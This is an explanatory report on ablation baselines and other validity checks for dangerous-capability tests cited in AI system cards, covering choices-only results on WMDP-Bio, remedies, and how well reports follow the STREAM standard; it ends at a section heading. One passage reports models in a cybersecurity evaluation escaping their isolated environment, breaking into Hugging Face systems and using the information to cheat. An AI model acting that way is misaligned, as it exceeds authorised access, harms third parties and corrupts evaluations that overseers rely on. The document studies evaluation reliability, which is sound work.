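# Reporting ablation baselines in system cards before dangerous-capability scores inform release

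## What is an ablation baseline, and how does a test score reach a release decision?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause great harm: helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, breaking into computer systems, or working for long stretches without human help, including on AI research. They publish the scores in a system card, the public report that accompanies a model (also called a model card or model report), and cite the scores when deciding whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

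An ablation baseline is a check on a dangerous-capability score. The tester removes something the test should require, such as the question, the image or the source code, runs the test again, and reports the new score beside the full one. If the model still does well, part of the full score may come from a shortcut, a way to score points without the capability under test. The wider issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the capability its makers say it measures.

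### One item, with and without its question

Here is an invented multiple-choice item.

*A gardener's tomato seedlings, grown on an indoor windowsill, are tall, thin and pale. What should she change first?*

- A. Stop watering them altogether.
- B. Give them more light, by moving them to a brighter window or under a lamp.
- C. Only ever water them at night.
- D. Always double the fertiliser.

The answer is B. A model that picks B after reading the question has probably connected pale, stretched stems with a lack of light, which is the knowledge the item is meant to test.

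With the question deleted, the model sees only the four options and an instruction to choose the correct one. It could still pick B, because B is the longest option and the others contain "altogether", "only ever" and "always", words that exam-writers tend to put into wrong answers. It could also infer the question from the options. They concern water, light and fertiliser, so the question is probably about a sickly indoor plant, and indoor plants are often short of light. The model could have seen the whole item, including the answer, in its training data, or it could guess and be right one time in four. A correct answer without the question is therefore no evidence that the model can diagnose these seedlings.

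A single item is too little evidence, so testers look at the whole test. Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 four-option items right with the questions and 110 right without them. Guessing would give about 50, so the other 60 or so suggest a shortcut. From the two totals alone, the number of items the model got right only with the question could be anywhere from 50 to 90, because some of the 110 may be items it got wrong when it could see the question. A tester who publishes the item-by-item overlap can give the exact figure. The model may also know some of the answers in the overlap, so subtracting 110 from 160 doesn't show how many answers it knows. The baseline shows only how much of the headline score could come from shortcuts, not how much actually does.

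This version of the check is called a choices-only test. Tests in other formats require removing something else, for example by replacing an image with a blank or a program's code with a description of the program.

### From a test run to a release decision

Developers write policies called safety frameworks. These set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which the developer calls for stronger safeguards or restricts release. A gating test is one whose result the developer cites as a reason for judging that a model has or has not reached a threshold.

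For example, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, participants with access to Mythos 5.2 worked on demanding scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders then marked their reports. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes the system card's result that no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility.

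Anthropic also reported graders' estimate that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But Anthropic described subtle and pervasive failures of judgment, such as overestimating the novelty of a small variation on existing work.

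The relevant threshold is Anthropic's CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a CB-2 model as one that could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. Low feasibility marks are a reason to doubt that a model can replace a rare expert, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

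*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the last step, Anthropic's release decision. The company made Fable available to all users, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model with looser safeguards.

Mowshowitz agreed with the CB-2 decision but rightly complained that nobody outside could tell what higher number would have changed it. An ablation baseline would fill another gap. The 15 days and the participants' statements are opinions about what people would have managed without Claude, while a comparison group working on the same scenarios without it would supply a measured score.

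A developer can instead fix the number in advance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical tests, gives an invented example in which human novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer registers beforehand that a model score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill, while a score of 60% or more would be minor evidence for it and would call for further testing. A developer who then reports a score of 50% and concludes that the model lacks the capability of concern is making a rule-out claim, which is a claim that test results show the model is below a threshold.

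Few capability judgments depend on a single test score. McCaslin and colleagues' standard does not require any single test to be sufficient to rule a capability in or out. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic based its argument on a portfolio of evaluations. The company said the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across them and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2. Anthropic then released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards already in use on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The company said it held its judgment that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

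Other developers word their conclusions differently. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's determination that both models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, and that only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. According to his *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google concluded that it could not rule out various thresholds for that model. He also found many of Google's scores impossible to interpret.

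A shortcut in one test need not overturn a release decision, but it changes how much that test should count. Readers can adjust for this only if they can see the check for the shortcut.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that a dangerous-capability test should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harmful outcome, compared with the tools the actor already has. Even a multiple-choice score that reflected only the model's knowledge would not measure this. An ablation baseline addresses the earlier question of whether the score reflects the tested knowledge or skill at all.

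### Two meanings of "ablation"

The word "ablation" is confusing because researchers use it for almost any experiment in which they remove or switch off a component. An ablation baseline removes information to look for shortcuts. Much of what safety reports call ablation is an alternative-condition test, which is a rerun with different tools, safeguards or computing budget to see how much the score changes.

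Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, which covers 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, illustrates the difference. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. Disabling safeguards is a sensible alternative condition, since a model that refuses to look for bugs would appear less able than it is. But a model might remember some of the vulnerabilities because they were already public, and switching safeguards on or off doesn't show how many. An ablation baseline would test this by giving the model only the name and version of each program, without the source code, and counting how many flaws it could still describe.

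McCaslin and colleagues put both ideas into one reporting criterion, on "ablations/alternative testing conditions". To meet the minimum, a developer must report results from major, safety-relevant variations on the main test, such as different levels of safeguards or access to tools, or state that it ran none. Their sample table varies scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), resource limits and the number of attempts, and the invented mean score rises from 47.3% to 63.7%. Elsewhere, they warn that multiple-choice tests may contain learnable artifacts that help a model pick the right answer. Still, a developer could fill in the whole sample table and earn full credit on that criterion without ever testing the model with the questions hidden.

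Alternative-condition tests are useful because they provide evidence about elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full capability. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. But these tests cannot replace an ablation baseline, which a card may lack even if it reports a dozen of them.

### Where partial-input baselines came from

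Research on images and language has long tested models with part of the input removed. In visual question answering, a system answers a question about a picture. *VQA* (2015), which introduced one of the main datasets, reported results for models that saw only the image or only the question, alongside results for the full system. On another dataset, *Ask Your Neurons* (2015) reported scores of 17.15% for a model that never saw the picture, 19.43% for the best model with vision, and 7.86% for people who answered without seeing the picture.

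The closest precursor to the choices-only test came a year later. In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) trained a model on the candidate answers alone, without the picture or the question, and it chose the correct answer from four options 52.9% of the time. Their best model, which also used the picture and the question, reached 67.1%.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, called their question-only models "ablations" and used them to quantify how far a system had succeeded in using the image. They explained that models could guess answers from the question alone because the people who wrote the questions could see the pictures and tended to ask about things that were there. For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" every time scored 87%. The researchers then collected, for most questions, a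 second, similar picture with a different answer. When they tested models trained on the old data on the new test, the question-only score fell from 48.21% to 41.40% and the best full system's score fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. The two drops are nearly equal, which suggests that most of what the full system lost had come from guessing from the question alone. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (2018) described the question-only model as a standard baseline presented alongside such datasets.

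Language researchers ran into the same problem with natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% correctly on SNLI, the largest dataset of the time, where always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had fallen into patterns, such as using negation to write contradictions. Asked to contradict a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one wrote that she was *not* taking money for them. Negation words were therefore a strong sign of the "contradiction" label. The researchers then split the test into easy items, which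 the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones, so it had real skill, but less than its overall score suggested.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same thing on ten datasets. On six, their hypothesis-only model clearly beat the score from always guessing the most common label, and on one of those it beat the best published result from any system that had seen both sentences. They asked that future dataset reports include the baseline, an earlier form of the request about system cards. They also noted that a model answering from part of the input may be using knowledge of the world, which can be a fair part of understanding, or statistical quirks of the dataset, which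 are not. The tomato item has the same ambiguity, because working backwards from "light" and "fertiliser" takes some knowledge of plants.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways in inference datasets written by language models instead of crowd workers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still used a hypothesis-only model to find such giveaways.

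The method has changed since 2018. The older studies trained a new classifier on the partial input, often with hundreds of thousands of examples from which to learn a dataset's quirks. A tester today can prompt a finished model with the question missing. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, left chat models out of their experiments because training may have taught such models to reject a prompt that contains no question. A low choices-only score from a chat model could therefore mean that the choices alone don't give away the answers, or only that the model refused to answer, so a tester should report how often it refused.

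### Five checks and how to code them

An ablation baseline is one of several checks on whether a score means what it appears to mean. Each of the five below detects a different fault.

| Check | What the tester does | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Ablation baseline | Removes information or resources the test should require and reports the score beside the full one | The model can score through a shortcut |
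| (b) Contamination or answer-leak check | Looks for test questions or answers in the training data, or in sources the model can reach during the test | The model recalled or found the answers |
| (c) Scoring audit | Reviews a sample of graded answers for false passes and false fails | The answer key or grader is wrong |
| (d) Alternative-condition test | Reruns the test with other tools, safeguards or budgets | The score depends heavily on the set-up |
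| (e) Positive control | Runs a reference solution, or a person or system known to be capable | The test fails to register the capability when it is present |

Checks (a) and (b) overlap because contamination alone can produce a high choices-only score. Cao and colleagues deliberately trained a model on items from 15 subjects of a well-known benchmark, then tested it with the questions hidden. Its score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 subjects kept out of training. The experiment does not prove that contamination causes every high choices-only score.

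Answers can also leak while a test is running. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as reported by CSIS, models in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment, broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat. Hiding the question from a model would not have caught this, so testers have to read the logs.

A scoring audit checks for scores that are too low as well as too high. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a rigid answer key, such as one that rejects correct answers in other units, can lower a capable model's score, and that a lenient key gives credit for guesses. A model used as a grader may favour answers from models in its own family.

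Positive controls matter most when the score is low, because a model's failure on a test that nobody can pass is weak evidence about the model. Jabri and colleagues listed human accuracy of 96.0% beside their results, which shows that people could answer the questions.

Four codes describe what a developer discloses about each check. "Result reported" means that the card includes a number or a specific finding, favorable or not. "Said to be done, no result" means that the card includes a statement such as "we checked for contamination" but no finding. "Not applicable" means that the check makes no sense for the test's format. For example, a choices-only test can't be run on an exercise without answer options, though another kind of ablation baseline may still be possible. "Not mentioned" means that the card doesn't mention the check.

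A developer may have run the check even if its system card doesn't mention it. The team may have left it out for lack of space or interest, or for security. McCaslin and colleagues themselves recommend that developers keep hazardous details out of public reports, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the card. Only the developer, or someone with access to its records, can confirm that an unmentioned check was not run.

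## How much of a multiple-choice score can come from shortcuts?

Ablation baselines are easiest to run on multiple-choice tests, and researchers have run one on WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions on topics such as virology, genetic engineering and bioterrorism. Subject-matter experts wrote the questions, which are harmless in themselves. Researchers use the score as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon.

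In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated whether deleting such material from a model's training data would leave the model ignorant of it. They needed a score that reflected knowledge, but had reason to distrust WMDP-Bio because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the items right, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore gave three openly available models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%.

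All three models answered the same 405 items correctly, or 31.81% of the test. Three independent guessers would all be right on about 20 items, and three models with these accuracies would all be right on about 179 if their successes were unrelated. The extra overlap suggests that something in those items reveals the answer, though the models' training data may also overlap.

Llama 3.3 had the highest score of the three models, and memorization of the test is unlikely to explain it. O'Brien and colleagues included the model because its reported knowledge cutoff, December 2023, is before WMDP's release in March 2024. Its training data could still have included the scientific papers behind the questions.

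The researchers labelled the 405 items "shortcut-exploitable" and kept the other 868 as a subset called WMDP-Bio Robust. The name slightly overstates the subset's robustness, because an item stayed in if even one of the three models missed it. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total correct answers shows that Llama 3.3 still answered 33.5% of the robust items correctly without the question, Llama 4 Scout 28.7% and OLMo 2 26.8%. Those figures are close to chance, but the items were filtered using the same three models' answers, so a fourth model might do better.

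### What happened when the biology was gone

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one of them on unfiltered data. For another, a strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. A weak filter used the same list, but for the last phase of training, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored some. The team then gave the models the ordinary test, with both questions and options.

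| Training data | All 1,273 items | 405 shortcut items | 868 robust items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

(The strongly filtered model's two subset scores imply 39.3% overall, so one of its three figures is slightly off.)

The unfiltered model scored lower with the questions than Llama 3.3 did without them. Both filtered models scored lower than the rule of picking the longest answer.

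Strong filtering lowered scores by about 24 points on the shortcut items and about 9 on the robust ones. If models could solve the shortcut items only through superficial cues such as length, deleting biology from the training data should have had little effect on those scores. The large drop suggests that models use biological knowledge to answer some of these items correctly, and that they may sometimes do so even when shown only the answer choices. This is an inference from the table, not a finding of the paper.

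Filtering lowered scores by more points on the shortcut items than on the robust ones, but the shortcut items also started higher. The unfiltered model scored 48 points above chance on the shortcut items and 18 points above chance on the robust ones, and strong filtering removed about half of that margin in both cases. Weak filtering removed a smaller share of the margin on the shortcut items (34%) than on the robust ones (51%). Biological knowledge therefore seems to help on both groups, with no sign that it helps more on the shortcut items. The models could also see the questions, so these scores don't isolate how well they could do from the answer choices alone. A direct test would hide the questions from the filtered and unfiltered models and compare their choices-only scores.

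By contrast, a failed experiment in the same paper suggests that cues that have little to do with knowledge can raise scores. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to contain false information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the training data. The false information could not have taught the models true facts, but the filtered models' scores for hazardous biology often went up. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biology-like text, even when wrong, helped the models exploit cues in the tests.

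Practice with the multiple-choice format mattered less. The unfiltered and weakly filtered models each gained about 2 points on the robust items after extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents screened with the keyword list.

The inflation also affects models other than these small, lightly trained ones. The conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2026) reports scores between 61% and 72% on the whole test for six other open models. Each model's score fell by about 8 to 10 points when only the robust items counted. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best of them, went from 72.43% to 64.63%. These drops are real, but much smaller than one might expect given that models can get half the test right without the questions.

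### A simple correction and its assumptions

A reader who has only the totals can make a rough correction. Suppose that a share *s* of the items is solvable by shortcut, that the model gets all of those right, and that it gets a share *k* of the remaining items right. Its full score *p* is then

*p* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*k*,

which rearranges to

*k* = (*p* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

In an invented 200-item test, a model scores 0.64 and the shortcut share is 0.45. The model got 128 items right, and 90 of the items are solvable by shortcut. If it got all 90 of those right, it answered 38 of the other 110 correctly, so *k* is about 0.35, roughly half the raw score.

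The WMDP-Bio results show how the correction's first assumption can fail. For the unfiltered model, *p* is 0.528 and *s* is 0.318, taking the 405 items as the shortcut share. The formula gives a *k* of 0.31, but the model scored 0.43 on the other items. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes the model gets every shortcut item right, and it got only 73% of them right. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 89% of them right, and the formula comes closer, giving 0.60 against a measured 0.65. If *s* is accurate, the formula therefore gives a lower bound for *k*.

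Using the raw choices-only score as the shortcut share, *s*, overcorrects for shortcuts because that score includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 0.45 on a four-option test without the questions, and guesses wherever it finds no shortcut, the shortcut share is (0.45 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.27. Using 0.27 instead of 0.45 in the invented example raises *k* from 0.35 to 0.51.

Even with an accurate *s*, *k* includes guesses on the remaining items and leaves out anything the model knows about the shortcut items, so it does not measure what the model knows. A developer who has the item-by-item results can skip the formula and publish the score on each group, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

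### When answering without the question takes skill

One of the shortcut items that O'Brien and colleagues print asks why mice that have already met H1N1 influenza partly resist a lethal dose of H5N1. One option mentions H5N1 and another mentions H1N1, so a reader who can't see the question could guess that it concerns immunity carrying over from one strain to another. The correct option refers to immune responses against "conserved" proteins, which differ little between strains. Making that connection takes some knowledge of immunology, but the correct option is also the longest of the four, by two characters, so choosing the longest answer also works.

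Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried to separate these routes to an answer. They tested four open models on three general benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense about everyday situations). In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairings, the choices-only score beat the score from always giving the most common answer, by as much as 33 points.

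To test for memorization, the researchers kept the question but made all four options identical, left them blank, or deleted them. A model could then pick the right letter only by remembering it, and only once did a model beat the baseline, by a small margin. Next, the researchers showed each option alone and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse on this test than when they saw all the options together, so they must have gained something by comparing options.

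Finally, the researchers asked each model to write the missing question and then answer it. This worked about as well as the ordinary choices-only prompt. They then examined 43 ARC items on which Llama 2 had picked the correct option after writing a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of them, the invented question meant the same as the original. Balepur and colleagues concluded that models can sometimes recover the question, but that this can't explain all of their choices-only success. They also recommended reporting choices-only scores beside the usual ones.

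Newer models reason step by step before they answer, which gives researchers a written trace to study. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025; published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026), Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. When shown only the answer choices, every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

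Reasoning raised ordinary accuracy in 25 or 27 of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark (the paper gives both numbers), but raised choices-only accuracy in only 15. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning scored about the same with the question as without it, which casts doubt on their ordinary scores. When they were allowed to reason, they scored clearly higher with the question. A choices-only baseline therefore needs the same reasoning settings as the run it accompanies.

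The researchers then read 180 choices-only traces from ARC, drawn equally from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3, and sorted the strategies. Some were plainly superficial, such as one model's choice of "1.5" because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, noticed how the options related to one another, or guessed the question. When a model guessed the question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues therefore reject the common view that success on partial input is always a flaw in the model or the test.

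The strength of this objection depends on whether the traces describe how the models reached their answers. The traces passed some sensible checks. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked, and when the researchers planted an oddity among the options, such as the word "banana", the models either mentioned it or switched answers. But a trace can fit an answer without having produced it, and the researchers treat the traces only as "soft evidence". They also couldn't rule out that a model had seen an item in training and half remembered the question it "inferred", although no inferred question matched the original word for word. Shallow cues predicted failure on ARC, but on MMLU no strategy predicted either success or failure.

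The objection is still right that a high choices-only score doesn't prove that the items are badly written or that the model knows nothing. But this is less reassuring for a test of dangerous capability, because someone trying to make a weapon has no list of four options to work from. A model that reconstructs a question from its options has shown knowledge of the field and skill at taking tests, but it hasn't shown that it could supply the answer without the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) gives an example in which DeepSeek V3 picks the right option on a multiple-choice item but gets the same question wrong when the options are missing.

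A high choices-only score shows that a particular model can beat chance from the answer options alone, but not whether it does so through skill or a superficial cue.

A low choices-only score is less reassuring than it seems, because it depends on how the model is prompted and whether it is trained for the task. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger told models to use "any strategy necessary". When they switched to a standard prompt from the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 48.4% to 41.3% on ARC. They found that such drops came mainly from models declining to answer. Chandak and colleagues got 23% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, by prompting a small Qwen model with the choices alone. After they trained the same model to pick correct answers from the choices, it scored 41%.

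### The dispute over contamination

Cao and colleagues attribute most choices-only success to contamination, while Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger found no evidence that memorization alone explained it. These findings conflict less than they seem to.

Cao and colleagues tested 17 open models on six benchmarks. Shuffling the options hardly changed the choices-only scores; on ARC the average went from 38.37% to 38.19%. They then kept each correct answer but replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions in the same dataset. Qwen2-72B's choices-only score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, which the researchers took as a sign that models had memorized particular sets of options.

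If so, the 2024 memorization test would have missed it, because that test could detect only a remembered letter. A model that still finds the answer after the options are shuffled must be relying on the text rather than the letter.

But the swap can't show whether a model memorized the test, because it would also lower the score of a model that had memorized nothing. A model can't infer a common question from options taken from unrelated questions, and those options also change which one looks like the odd one out. Cao and colleagues' experiment with deliberate contamination is better evidence, and it shows that contamination can produce high choices-only scores. Llama 3.3's score on WMDP-Bio, a test released after the model's cutoff, suggests that high scores can also occur without contamination. A tester who finds a high choices-only score should therefore check for contamination before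 deciding what caused it.

### Remedies and what they cost

Discarding the items that models can solve without the question requires no new writing and only a few extra runs. But it removed almost a third of WMDP-Bio, and those items carried information. Judging by the subset scores, strong filtering reduced the model's correct answers by 172, and 98 of those were on the shortcut items, so a researcher who looked only at the robust subset would miss more than half of the effect.

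Cao and colleagues used a stricter rule. They shuffled each item's options four times and discarded the item if any of their models answered at least two of the four versions correctly without the question. A model guessing at random would get at least two right on 26% of items, so screening with many models can discard many good items by chance. One of the six benchmarks, C-Eval, had too few items left to score. Cao and colleagues also screened items with the same models they were testing, so those models' scores were bound to fall somewhat. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by screening with models other than the ones they had trained.

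Removing questions with shortcuts doesn't guarantee a clean test either. Other researchers had already built GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag, and models prompted with only the answer choices did worse on it than on the original. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on GoldenSwag's answer choices, and it picked the right one 93% of the time without the question. The same approach scored 87% on the original HellaSwag. The cleaning had removed the shortcuts that prompting revealed but left others that a trained model could find.

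**Rewriting items.** Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe a question that asks which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model wrongly chose the bottle. Rewriting keeps the item in the test, but someone has to diagnose and rewrite each one, and for a test like WMDP-Bio that person must be an expert. The researchers present only this item, as a case study, and leave a full evaluation to others.

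In **cloze scoring**, the tester puts each answer after the question separately, so the model never sees the options side by side. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 WMDP-Bio items that make no sense in this format, such as those with "both A and C" as an option, leaving 1,076.

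Scores fell much further under cloze scoring than they had on the robust subset. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct dropped from 72.43% on the full test to 46.28% and lost its lead to Tulu-3 8B, which scored 49.81%. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from closing shortcuts and how much from a format that suits the models badly. Because cloze scoring gives a model no chance to reason before it answers, it could easily understate a reasoning model's knowledge, which is the worse error for a developer making a rule-out claim. The tester also needs access to the model's internal probabilities. Some shortcuts remain open too, since a model may favor an answer because it sounds like a correct one.

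**Open-ended answers.** Chandak and colleagues favour removing the options. In their method, called answer matching, the model writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as a reference answer. They compared several grading methods with the true grades on a set of mathematics problems, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models got credit for answers they couldn't produce themselves. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a small model as the grader. On harder science questions, recent models graded answers about as consistently as two human graders agree with each other.

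In an intermediate format, which the paper credits to the Virology Capabilities Test, the model sees one option at a time and judges whether it is correct. This format did better than ordinary multiple choice in the mathematics comparison but far worse than answer matching.

Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice. The extra work is in preparing the questions, because each must be specific enough to have one correct answer. Questions like "Which of the following is a challenge in..." don't meet that standard, so evaluators have to drop or rewrite them. The grader is also a new source of error, which makes auditing the scoring more important.

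*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) uses a debiased protocol that keeps the options but replaces the letters A to D with identical dashes. The model must write out its chosen answer in full, and software matches it to the nearest option. To show why letters are a problem, the researchers built a test from random words, on which no model should beat 25%. They included five worked examples in the prompt and put the correct answer in the same position in every example and test item. Some models then scored above 95%. With the dashes, several models dropped to near chance, although others stayed at around 50%.

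On real benchmarks, the protocol cut the variance in scores between different orderings of the options to about a third of its original level, for roughly 3% more computing time. It is worth using, but it does very little about the shortcuts in WMDP-Bio, because the model can still detect which answer is longest and infer the question from the options. Cao and colleagues' shuffling result also suggests that position contributes almost nothing to choices-only success.

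| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Removing items | Shortcuts that the screening models found | Loses items that also reflect knowledge; other shortcuts survive |
| Rewriting items | The particular giveaway in each item | Expert time |
| Cloze scoring | Comparison between options | Needs the model's probabilities; allows no reasoning; may understate knowledge |
| Open-ended answers | Any use of the options | Each question needs a single correct answer; the grader can err |
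| ABCD protocol | Use of letters, and much of the copying from examples | Options stay visible, so most choices-only shortcuts remain |

For a test of dangerous knowledge, open-ended answers come closest to what an evaluator wants to measure, where the questions allow them. A developer who needs to keep a multiple-choice test, perhaps to compare a new model with older ones, can leave it unchanged and publish the choices-only score and the item-by-item overlap. If the developer removes or rewrites items instead, GoldenSwag is a good reason to repeat the choices-only test afterwards with a model not used in the cleaning.

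## Do system cards report these checks for biological and chemical tests?

A choices-only score would take up one line in a system card, and the obvious place to ask for it is the STREAM reporting standard. McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 questions, in six groups, cover the threat a test is relevant to, the test's construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the baselines for comparison, and the interpretation of results. The standard comes with a three-page template because evaluation teams often work under intense time pressure.

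STREAM covers benchmarks but not red-teaming (in which people probe a model for harmful help) or studies of how much a model improves human performance. It also rates only the quality of the reporting, so a developer can earn full marks for a clear account of a bad test.

Several of the 28 questions correspond to the five checks. A developer discloses much of what a scoring audit would find by explaining its quality control and saying whether human graders agreed with each other or with an automated grader. Human baseline scores can serve as a positive control. Criterion 4(iii) covers ablations and alternative conditions, but a developer can satisfy it without checking for shortcuts. The 28 questions include no specific request for an ablation baseline and no mention of contamination.

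### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these partly because the reports were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or had included too little about biology and chemistry for a comparison.

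For each benchmark in a report, the researchers marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Two of them usually worked independently, though only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the marks. All three had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others using the same rubric could disagree with some of the marks.

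At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully. (The total is 23 instead of 28 probably because some questions are alternatives. Dropping the three questions for one kind of grader, human or automated, and the two for tests without a human baseline leaves 23.) But the 16 are a composite of the best reporting on any test by any company. The individual tests did worse:

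| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 applicable |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The three reports often omitted different information. For example, all three included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about problems in virology laboratories. Google gave confidence intervals for its score but no human expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals.

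None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. The first two affect whether an outsider can propose or run an ablation baseline. Anthropic's report on Opus 4, for instance, included a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but showed none of them. A reader couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning, and so couldn't say what a tester should remove. Without full elicitation details, an outsider can't rerun the test under the same settings with the questions hidden.

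Developers may have good reasons to withhold some of this. Example questions could reveal hazardous information or end up in training data, and elicitation details could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues answer that a developer can redact the sensitive parts of a question, and that publishing one question creates far less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. For elicitation, they repeat STREAM's advice to give sensitive details to an independent body.

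We can't tell from a mark on criterion 4(iii) whether any of the three developers ran an ablation baseline. But in the o3 report, OpenAI describes rewriting ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test, as open-ended questions to make it "harder and more realistic", and this change also removes the choices-only shortcut. Reed and colleagues praise OpenAI for explaining the change clearly, and contrast this explanation with how the report handled VCT.

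### One virology test in two answer formats

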